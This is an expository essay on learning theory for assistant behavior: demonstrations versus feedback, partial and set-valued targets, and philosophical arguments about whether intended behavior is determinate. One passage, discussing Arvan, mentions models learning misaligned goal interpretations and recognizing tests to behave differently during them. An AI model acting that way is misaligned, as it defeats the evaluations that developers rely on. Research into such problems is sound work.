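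A response that is acceptable under several standards is a valid demonstration for all of them, so a learner that sees only such responses must find a response that they all allow. Let I(H) be the class of all intersections of at most ℓ + 1 standards from H, each defined wherever the intersection is nonempty. Hanneke and colleagues proved the general theorem that H is learnable from demonstrations exactly when I(H) is learnable from full sets. In the example, g and h_b intersect in the single response 2 + b(x), so I(H) contains every possible assignment of full answers and refusals to requests, and no learner can succeed on all of those assignments.

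The number ℓ + 1 comes from the following argument. If a collection of sets has no common response, then each response in any one set is missing from some other set in the collection. Since each set has at most ℓ responses, one set and at most ℓ others already have no common response. Intersections of more than ℓ + 1 sets therefore create no new difficulty.

According to the paper's AI statement, the researchers themselves proved the theorem on full sets and bandit feedback for finite k, and developed the other results with help from Claude and ChatGPT. The three-response example is easy to check by hand.

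### The cost of demonstrations

Even when demonstrations are enough, the learner may need many of them. The bound is of order d/ε^ℓ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is now the dimension of I(H). For ε = 1%, the factor 1/ε^ℓ is 10,000 if ℓ = 2 and a million if ℓ = 3. With full sets, the corresponding factor is 100 in both cases.

The case ℓ = 2 shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose that any response to a new request is unacceptable under at least 1% of the standards that still fit the data, and that three of these standards are drawn at random. The first allows at most two responses. The second has at least a 1% chance of excluding one of them, and the third has at least a 1% chance of excluding the other, so the three have no common response with probability at least 1 in 10,000. Standards that fit the data all allow the demonstrated responses, so they never conflict like this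 on the training requests. But m examples show only that conflicts on other requests are rarer than about 1 in m, so the learner needs around 10,000 examples to rule out a 1% error. For general ℓ and an error rate of ε, the probability of a conflict is at least ε^ℓ.

Some classes really do require this many demonstrations. In one construction by Hanneke and colleagues, again put in terms of the assistant, each request has one of 50 topics and comes from one of 50 kinds of user. For each of the 2,500 combinations, a coin flip decides whether the demonstrator answers or declines, and her response is always acceptable. The other response is also acceptable, with two exceptions. On one unknown topic, answering is wrong whenever she would decline, and for one unknown kind of user, declining is wrong whenever she would answer. On a combination that the assistant hasn't seen, answering therefore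 has a 1/50 × 1/2 = 1% chance of being wrong, and so does declining. The demonstrations depend only on the coin flips, so they contain no information about which topic or kind of user is the exception. To get well below 1%, the assistant has to see most of the combinations. If it were instead shown full sets of acceptable responses, a single set with only one response in it would identify either the topic or the kind of user.

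This is a worst case, and other classes with the same dimension need only on the order of 1/ε demonstrations. But ℓ is hard to bound for free text, because even small changes in wording create many more acceptable responses. According to Hanneke and colleagues, if ℓ has no upper limit, no dimension that depends only on the finite parts of a class, such as the VC or Littlestone dimension, can distinguish learnable classes from unlearnable ones.

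Demonstrations are also a poor guide when judges differ in what they accept. Suppose every user sends the same request. A third of the judges accept only a refusal, and the rest accept either a full or a partial answer and write each half the time. The developer then receives refusals, full answers and partial answers in equal numbers. She would receive the same mixture if a third accepted only the full answer and the rest accepted either of the other two, or if a third accepted only the partial answer. In each case the best response is wrong for a third of the judges, but the developer can't tell from the demonstrations which case she is in. Averaged over the three cases, any response is wrong for 4/9 of the judges. That is 1/9 more than the best response in each case, which matches the excess error that Hanneke and colleagues proved no number of demonstrations can remove.

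### Simple standards and simple demonstrators

The hard-to-learn classes above contain infinitely many standards. For a finite class, *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee that doesn't depend on how many responses are acceptable. The guarantee requires the true standard to belong to a known class R, but it holds however the demonstrator chooses among acceptable responses.

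The more common assumption is that the demonstrator belongs to a small class Π of policies, where a policy gives each possible response to a request a probability. Joshi and colleagues showed that if the demonstrator is always correct, assuming a small class R of standards is strictly weaker than assuming a small Π. Any Π can be turned into a class of at most |Π| standards by letting each policy define a standard that accepts exactly the responses the policy might give. An assistant that does well by the demonstrator's own standard in this class also does well by the true one. But a small R doesn't guarantee a small Π. If a single standard allows ten responses to each of 100 requests, a demonstrator could choose evenly from any nonempty subset of the ten for each request, which already gives 1,023¹⁰⁰ possible demonstrators, or about 10³⁰¹.

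This matters for maximum likelihood, which chooses the policy that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. If the demonstrator belongs to Π, the error of maximum likelihood after m demonstrations is on the order of log|Π|/m. If the developer knows only R, she must choose which policies to search. Joshi and colleagues showed that two natural choices can fail.

She could search all policies that are correct under some standard in R. Suppose R contains a strict standard, which accepts only a careful response, and a lax one, which also accepts a careless response. If the strict standard is true, all the demonstrations are careful, but they are also consistent with the lax standard. A policy that copies the demonstrations on the training requests and is careless on all others then has the highest possible likelihood, even though it is wrong on every new request. The policy that is always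 careful has the same likelihood, so the method does not favor it.

Alternatively, she could search only one policy per standard, the one that chooses evenly among the acceptable responses. Suppose a request has 200 possible responses. The true standard allows 101 of them, a rival standard allows 100, and only one response is acceptable under both. If the demonstrator always gives that response, its probability is 1/101 under the true standard's policy and 1/100 under the rival's. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the rival's policy however many demonstrations there are, and the resulting assistant gives a response that is acceptable under the true standard only 1% of the time.

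A majority vote among the standards that fit the demonstrations does learn eventually, but it can make up to |R| − 1 mistakes, because a demonstration may remove very few of the standards that allowed the learner's wrong response. The algorithm of Joshi and colleagues reduces this to log₂|R|. Every standard starts with weight 1, and the learner gives the response whose supporting standards have the largest total weight. When the demonstration arrives, the learner

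- sets to zero the weight of every standard that excludes the demonstrated response;
- doubles the weight of every standard that allows the demonstrated response but excludes the learner's own;
- leaves the other weights unchanged.

The total weight never rises. The learner chose the response with the most support, so the standards that allow its response but not the demonstrated one weigh at least as much as those that allow the demonstrated response but not the learner's. The first group loses all its weight, which at least cancels the doubling of the second. The true standard always allows the demonstrated response, so its weight never drops to zero, and it doubles whenever the learner errs. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the initial total of |R|, so M ≤ log₂|R|.

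For 1,024 standards the bound is ten mistakes, the same as the halving bound for 1,024 rules, even though the learner never finds out which of its responses were mistakes. If the learner may offer three responses and only one needs to be acceptable, a variant of the algorithm makes at most log₄ 1,024 = 5 mistakes.

For requests that arrive at random, the error after m correct demonstrations is on the order of log|R|/m. With probability 1 − δ, it is at most (16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ))/m. With 1,024 standards and logarithms to base 2, about 22,400 demonstrations guarantee an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, the learner still approaches her level of performance, but more slowly.

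This guarantee is consistent with the failure in the three-response example. With a million requests, that class has 2^1,000,000 + 1 standards, so the bound allows about a million mistakes, roughly one per request. Real standards could be just as hard to bound. Joshi and colleagues suggest picturing R as all the settings of a neural network that scores responses, which makes log|R| at most 32 times the number of parameters. For a billion parameters, that is 32 billion. The algorithm would need a separate weight for every setting, so nobody could run it at that scale. The theorem shows what the demonstrations make possible in principle.

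### What this means for supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer uses maximum likelihood to train a model on prompts paired with good responses. The guarantee for maximum likelihood relies on cloning, which means matching how often the demonstrator gives each response. Cloning can be much harder than answering acceptably. In an extreme case from Joshi and colleagues, every response to every question is acceptable. An assistant would then always be right without training, but no number of demonstrations would let it match an arbitrary demonstrator on infinitely many questions.

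A developer who hires hundreds of writers might therefore have a simple standard but a very complicated demonstrator, which would make the usual guarantee for SFT weak. SFT may still work in practice. In the first failure above, maximum likelihood allows a bad policy but doesn't require one, and a neural network trained on careful responses will probably be careful on new requests too. But the simplicity of the standard doesn't guarantee this success, which depends on how networks generalize.

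The results also affect how to interpret corrections. An editor who replaces the assistant's response with her own shows that hers is acceptable, but not that the original was unacceptable. A developer who counts every rewrite as an error may keep recording errors from an assistant that makes none, and if she removes every rule that disagrees with a rewrite, she may remove a perfectly good one. Asking the editor whether the original was acceptable would add the bandit feedback that made the three-response example easy.

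### Undefined cases

Some requests may have no standard at all, for instance because nobody has considered them. A partial target labels each request "answer" or "decline", or leaves it undefined, which learning theorists mark with a star. Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran developed the theory of classes of such targets in *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (2021). In this theory, training and test requests come only from the part where the target is defined. The learner still responds to every request, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the undefined ones.

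The VC dimension, counting only patterns without stars, still determines what is learnable. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) shows that a class of VC dimension d can be learned from roughly d³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε, even if the learner can access the class only by asking whether any rule in it fits a given set of labels.

Filling in the undefined cases so that the target becomes an ordinary function can make an easy problem impossible. Suppose a permissive policy requires an answer on some arbitrary set of requests, a restrictive policy requires a refusal on some arbitrary set, and each leaves all other requests undefined. If only defined requests arrive, the assistant can tell from the first label which kind of policy is the target and respond the same way from then on, so it makes at most one mistake.

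Suppose the labeling form has no "undefined" option, and the developer tells annotators to decline unless the policy requires an answer. Each permissive policy then becomes a total rule that answers the requests in its own set and declines all others. Since that set can be any set of requests, the completed class contains every function from requests to responses, and with infinitely many requests no learner can learn it. If the developer had instead told annotators to extend each policy's required response to all requests, the completed class would have contained only two rules.

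In other cases, no instruction to annotators would help. Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran proved that some partial classes have VC dimension 1, and so are easy to learn, although every total class that completes one of them has infinite VC dimension.

The proof uses graph coloring. It starts with n requests and a collection of partial policies, any two of which conflict on at most one request, where a conflict means that one policy answers and the other declines. The collection's VC dimension is at most 1, because producing all four patterns of answering and declining on two requests would require one policy that answers both and another that declines both, and these would conflict twice.

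The next step is to form a graph in which a line joins every two policies that conflict. A completion has to turn joined policies into different total rules, because they already disagree somewhere. If each total rule is a color, the completion colors the graph so that no line joins two points of the same color. Mathematicians have found collections of this kind for which the number of colors needed grows faster than any fixed power of n. A total class of VC dimension D contains at most (n + 1)^D different rules on n requests, so D must grow without limit. Combining the collections for every n into one class, with each collection's policies defined only on its own requests, gives a learnable class with no learnable completion. *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (2023) extends this to mistake bounds by giving a partial class that is learnable online but has no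 completion that is.

A developer who wants a label for every request could mark the undefined cases "either response is acceptable". The target is then total but set-valued. A collection of the sets {answer}, {decline} and {answer, decline} lacks a common response only if it contains both {answer} and {decline}, so the generalized Natarajan dimension of the new class equals the VC dimension of the partial one. By the theorem of Hanneke and colleagues, the new class is therefore still learnable from full sets and from bandit feedback. However, a developer who uses this label is claiming that both responses are fine, which is different from saying that nobody has decided yet, and may regret the claim once somebody does decide.

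Demonstrations can again fail. If a coin flip decides for each request whether the demonstrator answers or declines, her behavior fits two different policies. The permissive policy requires an answer wherever she answers, the restrictive policy requires a refusal wherever she declines, and each accepts either response to all other requests. If the two policies are equally likely, either response to a new request is wrong with probability 1/4.

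### When some simple policy is always acceptable

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Partial Feedback Online Learning* that this problem persists even if one very simple policy is always acceptable. In each round of their setup, the learner responds to a request and then sees one acceptable response, without finding out whether its own was acceptable.

Realizability can take two forms. In the set-realizable case, a fixed group of functions in the hypothesis class produces exactly the acceptable responses to each request. In the existence-realizable case, some function in the class always gives an acceptable response, but the other acceptable responses can be anything.

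In the set-realizable case with the two functions "always answer" and "always decline", the acceptable set is the same in every round. The first response the learner sees therefore stays acceptable, and the learner can repeat it and make at most one mistake. More generally, Shao and colleagues proved that with two possible responses and n functions, a learner can limit its mistakes to n.

In the existence-realizable case, the same two functions are enough to make learning impossible. In each round, the opponent shows the response the learner gave the lower probability. Over T rounds, the learner must favor one of the responses at least half the time. Suppose it is "answer". The opponent then declares that declining was acceptable in every round, and that answering was acceptable only in the rounds where the learner favored declining. Every response the learner was shown is acceptable under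 this rule. In at least T/2 rounds, the learner had at least a one-half chance of being wrong, so it makes at least T/4 errors in expectation, while "always decline" makes none.

Over 10,000 rounds, the regret is at least 2,500. In ordinary agnostic learning, where the learner sees the one correct label each round, the regret bound for two rules is √(½ · 10,000 · ln 2), or about 59. This result assumes the most hostile possible opponent, but the 25% error in the permissive and restrictive example has the same cause and requires only coin flips.

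These two functions don't contradict the bound of Joshi and colleagues, because a standard can be complex even when one simple policy satisfies it. If declining is always acceptable, answering could be acceptable in any subset of the T rounds, which allows 2ᵀ standards and a bound of about T mistakes. A developer who relies on demonstrations needs the whole standard to be simple, but one who collects yes-or-no feedback can rely on the simple policy alone, since an assistant that answers until somebody says "no" and always declines afterwards makes at most one mistake.

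### Generating acceptable responses without identifying the standard

Sometimes an assistant can learn from demonstrations to give acceptable responses without being able to work out the standard behind them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied this with a potentially infinite list of possible standards. Their setup has no prompts, so we can think of it as a single request with infinitely many acceptable responses. They call such a set of responses a language. The true language K is on a known list L₁, L₂, L₃, …. An opponent shows the members of K one at a time, in any order, so that each eventually appears. In every round, the learner must produce a response that the opponent hasn't yet shown. The learner generates in the limit if, after some finite number of rounds, all its responses belong to K.

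In the older problem of identification, the learner must settle on the right entry in the list. As *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) recounts, Gold proved in 1967 that this is impossible even for some simple lists, and he and Angluin ruled it out for most. Suppose the responses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are acceptable or all but one are. The opponent withholds response 1 and shows the others in order. If the learner never concludes that response 1 is the exception, the opponent withholds it forever and the learner fails. If it does, the opponent shows response 1 and withholds the next one that hasn't appeared. If this continues forever, every response eventually appears and there is no exception, but the learner changes its answer infinitely many times.

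Generation is easy here. In round t, the learner produces any response numbered above t that hasn't appeared. If response n is the exception, the learner can mistakenly produce it only before round n.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of languages. The obvious method, using the first language on the list that contains all the examples so far, doesn't work. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that if a larger language containing the target language K comes before K on the list, examples from K never rule out the larger one, so the learner may produce unacceptable responses forever.

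Their algorithm avoids this by preferring narrower languages, as *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines. The algorithm considers only languages that contain all the examples so far, and builds a chain from them in which each language lies inside all the earlier ones. In round t, it takes the last language in the chain among the first t entries of the list and produces a new response from it. After finitely many rounds, the examples have excluded every language that comes before K on the list and doesn't contain all of K. From then on, K is in the chain, and every later language in the chain lies inside K. Once t has also reached K's position on the list, every response is acceptable, even though the learner may never know which language is K.

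For a finite list, *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) reports that a fixed number of different examples is enough, regardless of which language is true or what order the examples come in. For infinite lists, the original theorem guarantees only that the errors eventually stop. In the numbered example, the learner can't tell whether it has passed the exception.

Because it prefers narrow languages, the learner may never produce most of the acceptable responses. An assistant that writes toasts, for example, could keep producing acceptable toasts that are all very similar. The algorithm also needs every example to be correct. A single unacceptable response among the demonstrations permanently removes K from consideration, just as one wrong label removes the target from the halving algorithm's list.

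## Arguments that nothing fixes a single target, and the replies

The theorems about set-valued and partial targets still assume that something determines which responses are acceptable. Even in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, there is a true language, though the learner may never identify it. Several philosophers and AI researchers have argued that intended behavior has no such standard, or none that a developer could discover.

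### Underdetermined and indeterminate targets

Suppose a user asks for the lethal dose of a painkiller and claims to be a nurse. He either is a nurse or isn't, but the assistant can't check. Now suppose a developer has named "a large quantity" as a warning sign, and a user asks about 60 kilograms of fertilizer. The developer never said where "large" begins, and she can't find out by learning more about the fertilizer.

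In the nurse's case the correct response is underdetermined, which means that a correct answer may exist but the available evidence doesn't single it out. In the fertilizer case it seems to be indeterminate, which means that there is no fact about which answer is correct, so no evidence could single it out. (Some philosophers think that even vague words have exact boundaries, which nobody can know. If they are right, the fertilizer case is underdetermined too.)

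A target is underdetermined if two standards fit all the evidence but disagree about some request. However, finding two such standards shows only that the kind of evidence collected so far doesn't fix the target. For example, a single yes-or-no question could distinguish the flexible standard from the all-or-nothing one, although no number of demonstrations could.

Indeterminacy is harder to establish, because the argument has to cover every kind of evidence, including kinds nobody has tried. Lasting disagreement between judges is some evidence for it, provided they have the same information, repeat their own labels when asked again, and can't name any discovery that would change their minds. But two such judges may have different standards that are each definite. In that case there is more than one target, and someone has to decide whose standard counts.

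A developer should look for a new kind of evidence if the target is underdetermined, but if it is indeterminate, more evidence won't help and she has to make a decision instead.

### The same behavior from opposite wishes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a learner that tries to infer what a person wants from what she does. They describe the person by a reward function R, which measures how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior and includes all her biases and mistakes. The learner sees only her behavior π, and any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π fits it.

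1. The learner's evidence about what a person wants is her behavior.
2. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two.
3. A preference for simple explanations doesn't favor the intended pair.
4. Therefore behavior and simplicity together don't single out what she wants.

The proof of the second premise takes one line. Let the planner ignore the reward function and always produce π.

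Suppose a judge labels 1,000 requests and marks 200 of them "decline". Ten of the 200 are mistakes, because she wanted the assistant to answer those requests. At least five descriptions of her fit the same labels.

| Description of the judge | Requests she wants declined |
|---|---|
| She labels what she wants, apart from ten slips | 190 |
| She always labels what she wants | 200 |
| She always labels the opposite of what she wants | 800 |
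| She labels the opposite of what she wants, apart from ten slips | 810 |
| She wants nothing and labels out of habit | None in particular |

The description with 810 reverses the true one. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so a reversed pair fits whatever the original fits. Asking the judge doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows what the judge would do in every situation, including how she would answer questions, and a judge who labels against her wishes may also answer against them.

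They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The descriptions without slips need only a record of her labels and a little extra code. The true description must also identify which ten labels were slips. If the slips have no pattern, this takes about 54 more bits, because there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten labels out of 200. Reversing the true description makes it barely longer, since it only adds two minus signs.

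Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this by pointing to the amount of detail in human biases. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full description of a person would have to include the size of this effect and the goods it applies to. The result also depends on the programming language, because a contrived language could make the intended pair the shortest.

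Choosing the wrong description can lead to many errors. An assistant that matches the judge's labels on k of the 1,000 requests makes 1,000 − k errors if she always labels what she wants, and k errors if she always labels the opposite of what she wants. Whatever k is, one of these numbers is at least 500. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that gives the same factor of one half for reward functions in general.

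Armstrong and Mindermann also give the best reply. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and these judgments often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A learner with the same assumptions could rule out the strange descriptions.

The usual assumption that labels are wrong less than half the time is a weak one. Without it, if a rule agrees with 75% of the labels, the target could be either that rule or its opposite, in which case 75% of the labels would be wrong. Systematic errors require stronger assumptions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a list of known biases may leave out important ones, and that a learner can't reliably infer biases from behavior without some constraint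 on the errors people make.

Evidence from inside a person's head could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his is better. She would use her cards in the first calculation and his behavior in the second, so anyone who could read her algorithm could tell which one she was making. That person would still have to assume that the variable labeled as her cards represents her cards.

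So it matters where the developer's assumptions come from. She has reasonable grounds for them if she also uses them to understand her colleagues. But if she picks them because she likes the resulting assistant, the target is partly her own invention.

I think the argument, in its basic form, shows only that the target is hard to find.

Counting the errors requires a fact about what the judge wanted. The stronger conclusion that there are many targets follows only with the further premise that a person's wishes are nothing more than people's judgments about them. Armstrong and Mindermann do define a reasonable description as one that fits human judgments of rationality, and they cite evidence that such judgments vary between cultures and even with the order of questions.

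### Rules that agree on every past case

Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein contains an argument against facts of this sort in general. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, a person has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A skeptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where

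x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Her past answers can't refute him, because the two functions agree on all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56.

The skeptic accepts the speaker's arithmetic and memory, lets her cite any fact about her behavior or her mind, and asks which of these facts makes it true that she meant addition by "plus". She might say that she was always disposed to answer 125. But she is also disposed to make mistakes, and she has no disposition to add numbers too long for her to read. A disposition also describes what she will say, while the meaning of "plus" is supposed to settle what she ought to say.

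1. If a person means addition by "plus", some fact about her makes this so and settles what she ought to answer in new cases.
2. No fact about her past use, her dispositions or her state of mind does this.
3. Therefore there is no fact that she means addition.

The skeptic concludes that meaning is indeterminate, so there is no fact about it to know. The same reasoning applies to any word, including "harmful". Suppose judges have labeled only requests shorter than 2,000 words. A standard that permits everything longer could still agree with all their labels. The judges would object that they never meant this standard, and the skeptic would ask what fact about them makes that true.

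*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) applies the argument to language models and concludes that a model based only on finite past uses can't capture what an expression means. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan claims to have proved that developers can never know whether a model has learned a misaligned interpretation of its goals until it misbehaves, and that safety tests give at best an illusion of progress.

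Arvan's conclusion is about what the model has learned. His argument assumes a target, because an interpretation has to be misaligned with something. It also needs qualifying, because a developer who tests 10,000 requests drawn at random from those that users send, and finds no failures, can be 95% confident that the model fails on at most about 0.03% of such requests. Arvan is right to worry about the cases this result doesn't cover, which are kinds of requests that users don't yet send and models that recognize tests and behave differently during them.

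One reply to the skeptic, which Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact about an individual speaker and appeals to the practice of her community. Other speakers may say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough. For an AI assistant, the correct response to a new request would then depend on what competent judges agree to say about it. But the community's past answers are also finite, so they fit deviant rules too. On this view, the target extends to new cases only as far as people's responses continue to agree.

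Another reply, associated with David Lewis, is that some rules are more natural than others, and that people mean the most natural rule that fits their use. Addition is more natural than quaddition, which changes abruptly at an arbitrary number. Kripke rejected a similar appeal to simplicity, arguing that it may help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the skeptic denies that there is such a fact. Lewis's view avoids this objection by making naturalness part of what fixes the meaning. It is less clear that naturalness would help with "harmful", since people may have several equally natural ideas of harm.

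The third reply is that all induction restricts the class of rules in advance. For example, a halving learner might consider only addition and 1,023 deviant versions of it, each of which breaks down at a different number from 57 to 1,079. If one of these rules is right, the learner makes at most ten mistakes. If the class contained every possible function, no learner could learn anything. An argument that rules out learning "harmful" because infinitely many rules fit the data would also rule out teaching children to add, or predicting that a bridge will hold.

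This reply explains how anyone could learn the rule, but it doesn't answer Kripke's skeptic, who can still ask what makes the rules in the class the right candidates. If the skeptic is right, though, there is also no fact about which digit a person means when she writes a 7, so handwriting recognition has no target function either. The argument therefore shows either that no target exists for anything people mean, or only that the target is hard to find from finite data. Either way, the problem isn't special to intended AI behavior.

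Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles often leave particular cases open, because two principles conflict or because none favors either response. This claim is more modest and harder to dismiss. Such cases can arise without deviant rules, when ordinary people read the same principle in different ways.

### Values without a common ranking

The third argument starts from such disagreements.

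1. Intended behavior depends on people's values.
2. These values differ between people, and one person's values may conflict without any common scale.
3. No method of combining conflicting values into one standard meets every condition that a reasonable method should meet.
4. Therefore nothing fixes a single target.

The best-known support for the third premise is a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about methods that turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. He required the collective ranking to place one option above another if everybody does, and to order any two options based only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only methods that meet both conditions follow the preferences of one fixed person.

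Majority voting can fail to pick a single best response. Suppose three judges rank three responses from best to worst. The first ranks them full answer, partial answer, refusal. The second ranks them partial answer, refusal, full answer. The third ranks them refusal, full answer, partial answer. By two votes to one, the full answer beats the partial answer, the partial answer beats the refusal, and the refusal beats the full answer, so each response loses to another.

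Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, doubts that Arrow's theorem applies to AI, partly because it assumes that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences. He relies instead on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's results about populations, which could matter to a system that allocates medical resources. The argument starts with a population of very happy people. Making them happier still and adding many lives barely worth living doesn't seem to make things worse. If enough lives are added, it seems at least as good to spread welfare equally, at a very low level slightly above that of the added people. Raising everyone's welfare a little, to a level that is still very low, is better. Yet the original population seems at least as good as any population at a very low level. Together, these four judgments imply that the population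 whose welfare was raised is better than itself.

Eckersley proposes that AI systems should be uncertain in such cases. A system could leave some comparisons open, but it has to leave at least two open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it. Or it could assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n judgments in a cycle, so the judgments' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one judgment has a probability of 1/n or more. For the four judgments about populations, 1/n is 25%, and for the three majority votes it is about 33%.

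These probabilities don't show that the target is indeterminate because, as Eckersley notes, they are compatible with one correct ranking that nobody knows. He thinks a person is sometimes torn between objectives that she can't trade off, which is different from finding two options equally good. If a judge considered two answers exactly equal, she would prefer either one after a small improvement to it. If she still can't choose after the improvement, she doesn't consider them equal, but she could be either torn or merely unsure.

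The third premise also requires more than a target function needs. A target function needs only a best response to each request, while the impossibility results concern complete rankings. If every judge puts the partial answer first, it can be the target even if nothing determines how the other two rank. The argument works only for requests where the conflict extends to which response is best, as it does with the three judges.

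### When the aggregation method is at fault

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that people often cite alongside Arrow's, but the two results show different things. The paper considers reward models that score a response by a linear function of its features, and examines whether the usual training methods meet two conditions. Pareto optimality requires that if every judge prefers one response to another, the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some available ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, the method returns that ranking.

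The Bradley-Terry model fails both. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the theorem covers every loss function that is strictly convex, or convex and nondecreasing, as long as some difference in scores gives a lower loss than a difference of zero. The unanimous comparison in the counterexample is between two responses with almost identical features. It has almost no effect on the total loss, so the other comparisons determine the ranking, which puts this pair in the wrong order.

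In this example, a ranking that agreed with all the majorities existed, but the method failed to find it. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that Ge and colleagues also adapted a voting rule that does meet the conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a practical algorithm that violates the conditions less often than the standard model. So this result gives a developer a reason to change her training method, but no reason to think that the target doesn't exist.

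### Großmann and Spizzirri on specifying values

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment is not well defined, citing Eckersley as well as Ge and colleagues. He distinguishes the normative problem of deciding what the target should be, the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what actions will lead to, and the dynamic problem of a target that changes.

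At most, the epistemic problem leaves the target underdetermined. In one of Großmann's examples, an assistant helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, and later a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar one. If the standard is what actually happens, nobody could have known the correct response in advance, but helping was correct if the standard is what people could reasonably have known at the time. Großmann prefers standards fixed in advance, because otherwise people can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards.

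To support the normative problem, he argues that people disagree even about narrow aims such as removing bias. Researchers who removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" from a model's representation of words kept the one between "queen" and "female", so they had to judge which associations are harmful stereotypes. He grants that developers can specify narrow targets, such as restricting an agent to approved actions. His conclusion therefore applies to "human values" as a whole and may not apply to a more limited assistant.

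In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) combines three problems. Facts about what people choose don't imply what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued. And AI systems create situations that existing concepts don't adequately cover. For example, "transparency" once meant giving clear explanations, but a model can give a clear explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer. Spizzirri argues that solving any one of these problems requires solving the others first, and that with more updating the problems change but remain.

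The three problems have different consequences for the target. Spizzirri himself says that if objective moral facts exist, the gap between "is" and "ought" becomes a problem of knowledge, so the target would be underdetermined. New situations show that a standard may be incomplete or need to change. Only the lack of a common measure could mean that no single answer is correct. The other two problems make alignment harder but do not strengthen the case for that conclusion.

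Spizzirri anticipates the reply that an assistant could keep every response that no other response beats. He argues that it still has to give one of them, which requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision each time. An arbitrary choice is harmless if all the remaining responses are acceptable, because the target is then a set of responses. His objection is stronger when every remaining response draws a serious complaint from somebody.

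### Fair processes and social roles

In a different reply, Gabriel (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to identify the true ones. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this in *A Matter of Principle* into the view that AI systems should follow principles produced by fair processes. They argue that developers have to be able to justify a system's behavior to the people it affects, and that "helpful, honest and harmless" is too incomplete to guide that behavior.

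Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replace preferences with standards for a social role. An assistant in a pharmacy would have to meet the standards of a good pharmacy assistant, whatever a particular customer prefers. The people affected would negotiate these standards. Each system would have its own standards, and so its own target. Unrelated roles would add to the total mistake bound just as unrelated contexts do.

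Großmann agrees that principles from a fair process are more plausible than a single correct value system, but replies that this moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. The same applies to negotiated roles.

Different processes select different answers for the judges who disagreed about the chemistry question. The 60% who work in laboratories rank the full answer first, and the 40% who work in schools rank the partial answer first. A direct vote selects the full answer, while Borda count selects the partial one. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* describes another process, in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. A cautious person who didn't know where she worked would choose the partial answer, because nobody ranks it last. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on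 the philosopher John Broome, proposes respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If all the judges' claims are equally strong, a lottery could do this by selecting the full answer with probability 60% and the partial answer with probability 40%. If the assistant held a new lottery for every request, the correct response to the same request could vary, so it would not be a function of the request.

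Großmann is right that the choice of process matters, but moving the problem to that choice is progress if the remaining disagreement is smaller or easier to live with. Here it is smaller, because none of these processes selects the refusal. In general, if people disagree about which of five processes to use, and each produces one rule, at most five rules remain in dispute, however many the class contains. Nobody needs to choose between the processes for requests on which those rules agree.

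It may not be easier. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that people also have to ask who decides on the principles. In *New AISoLA contribution on Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, the research center CERTAIN summarizes a recent paper. According to the summary, democratic procedures are harder to defend than people commonly think, and rule by experts alone also falls short. The paper recommends combining expert judgment, public participation and institutional safeguards. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) argues that crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions all lack sufficient justification and political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree.

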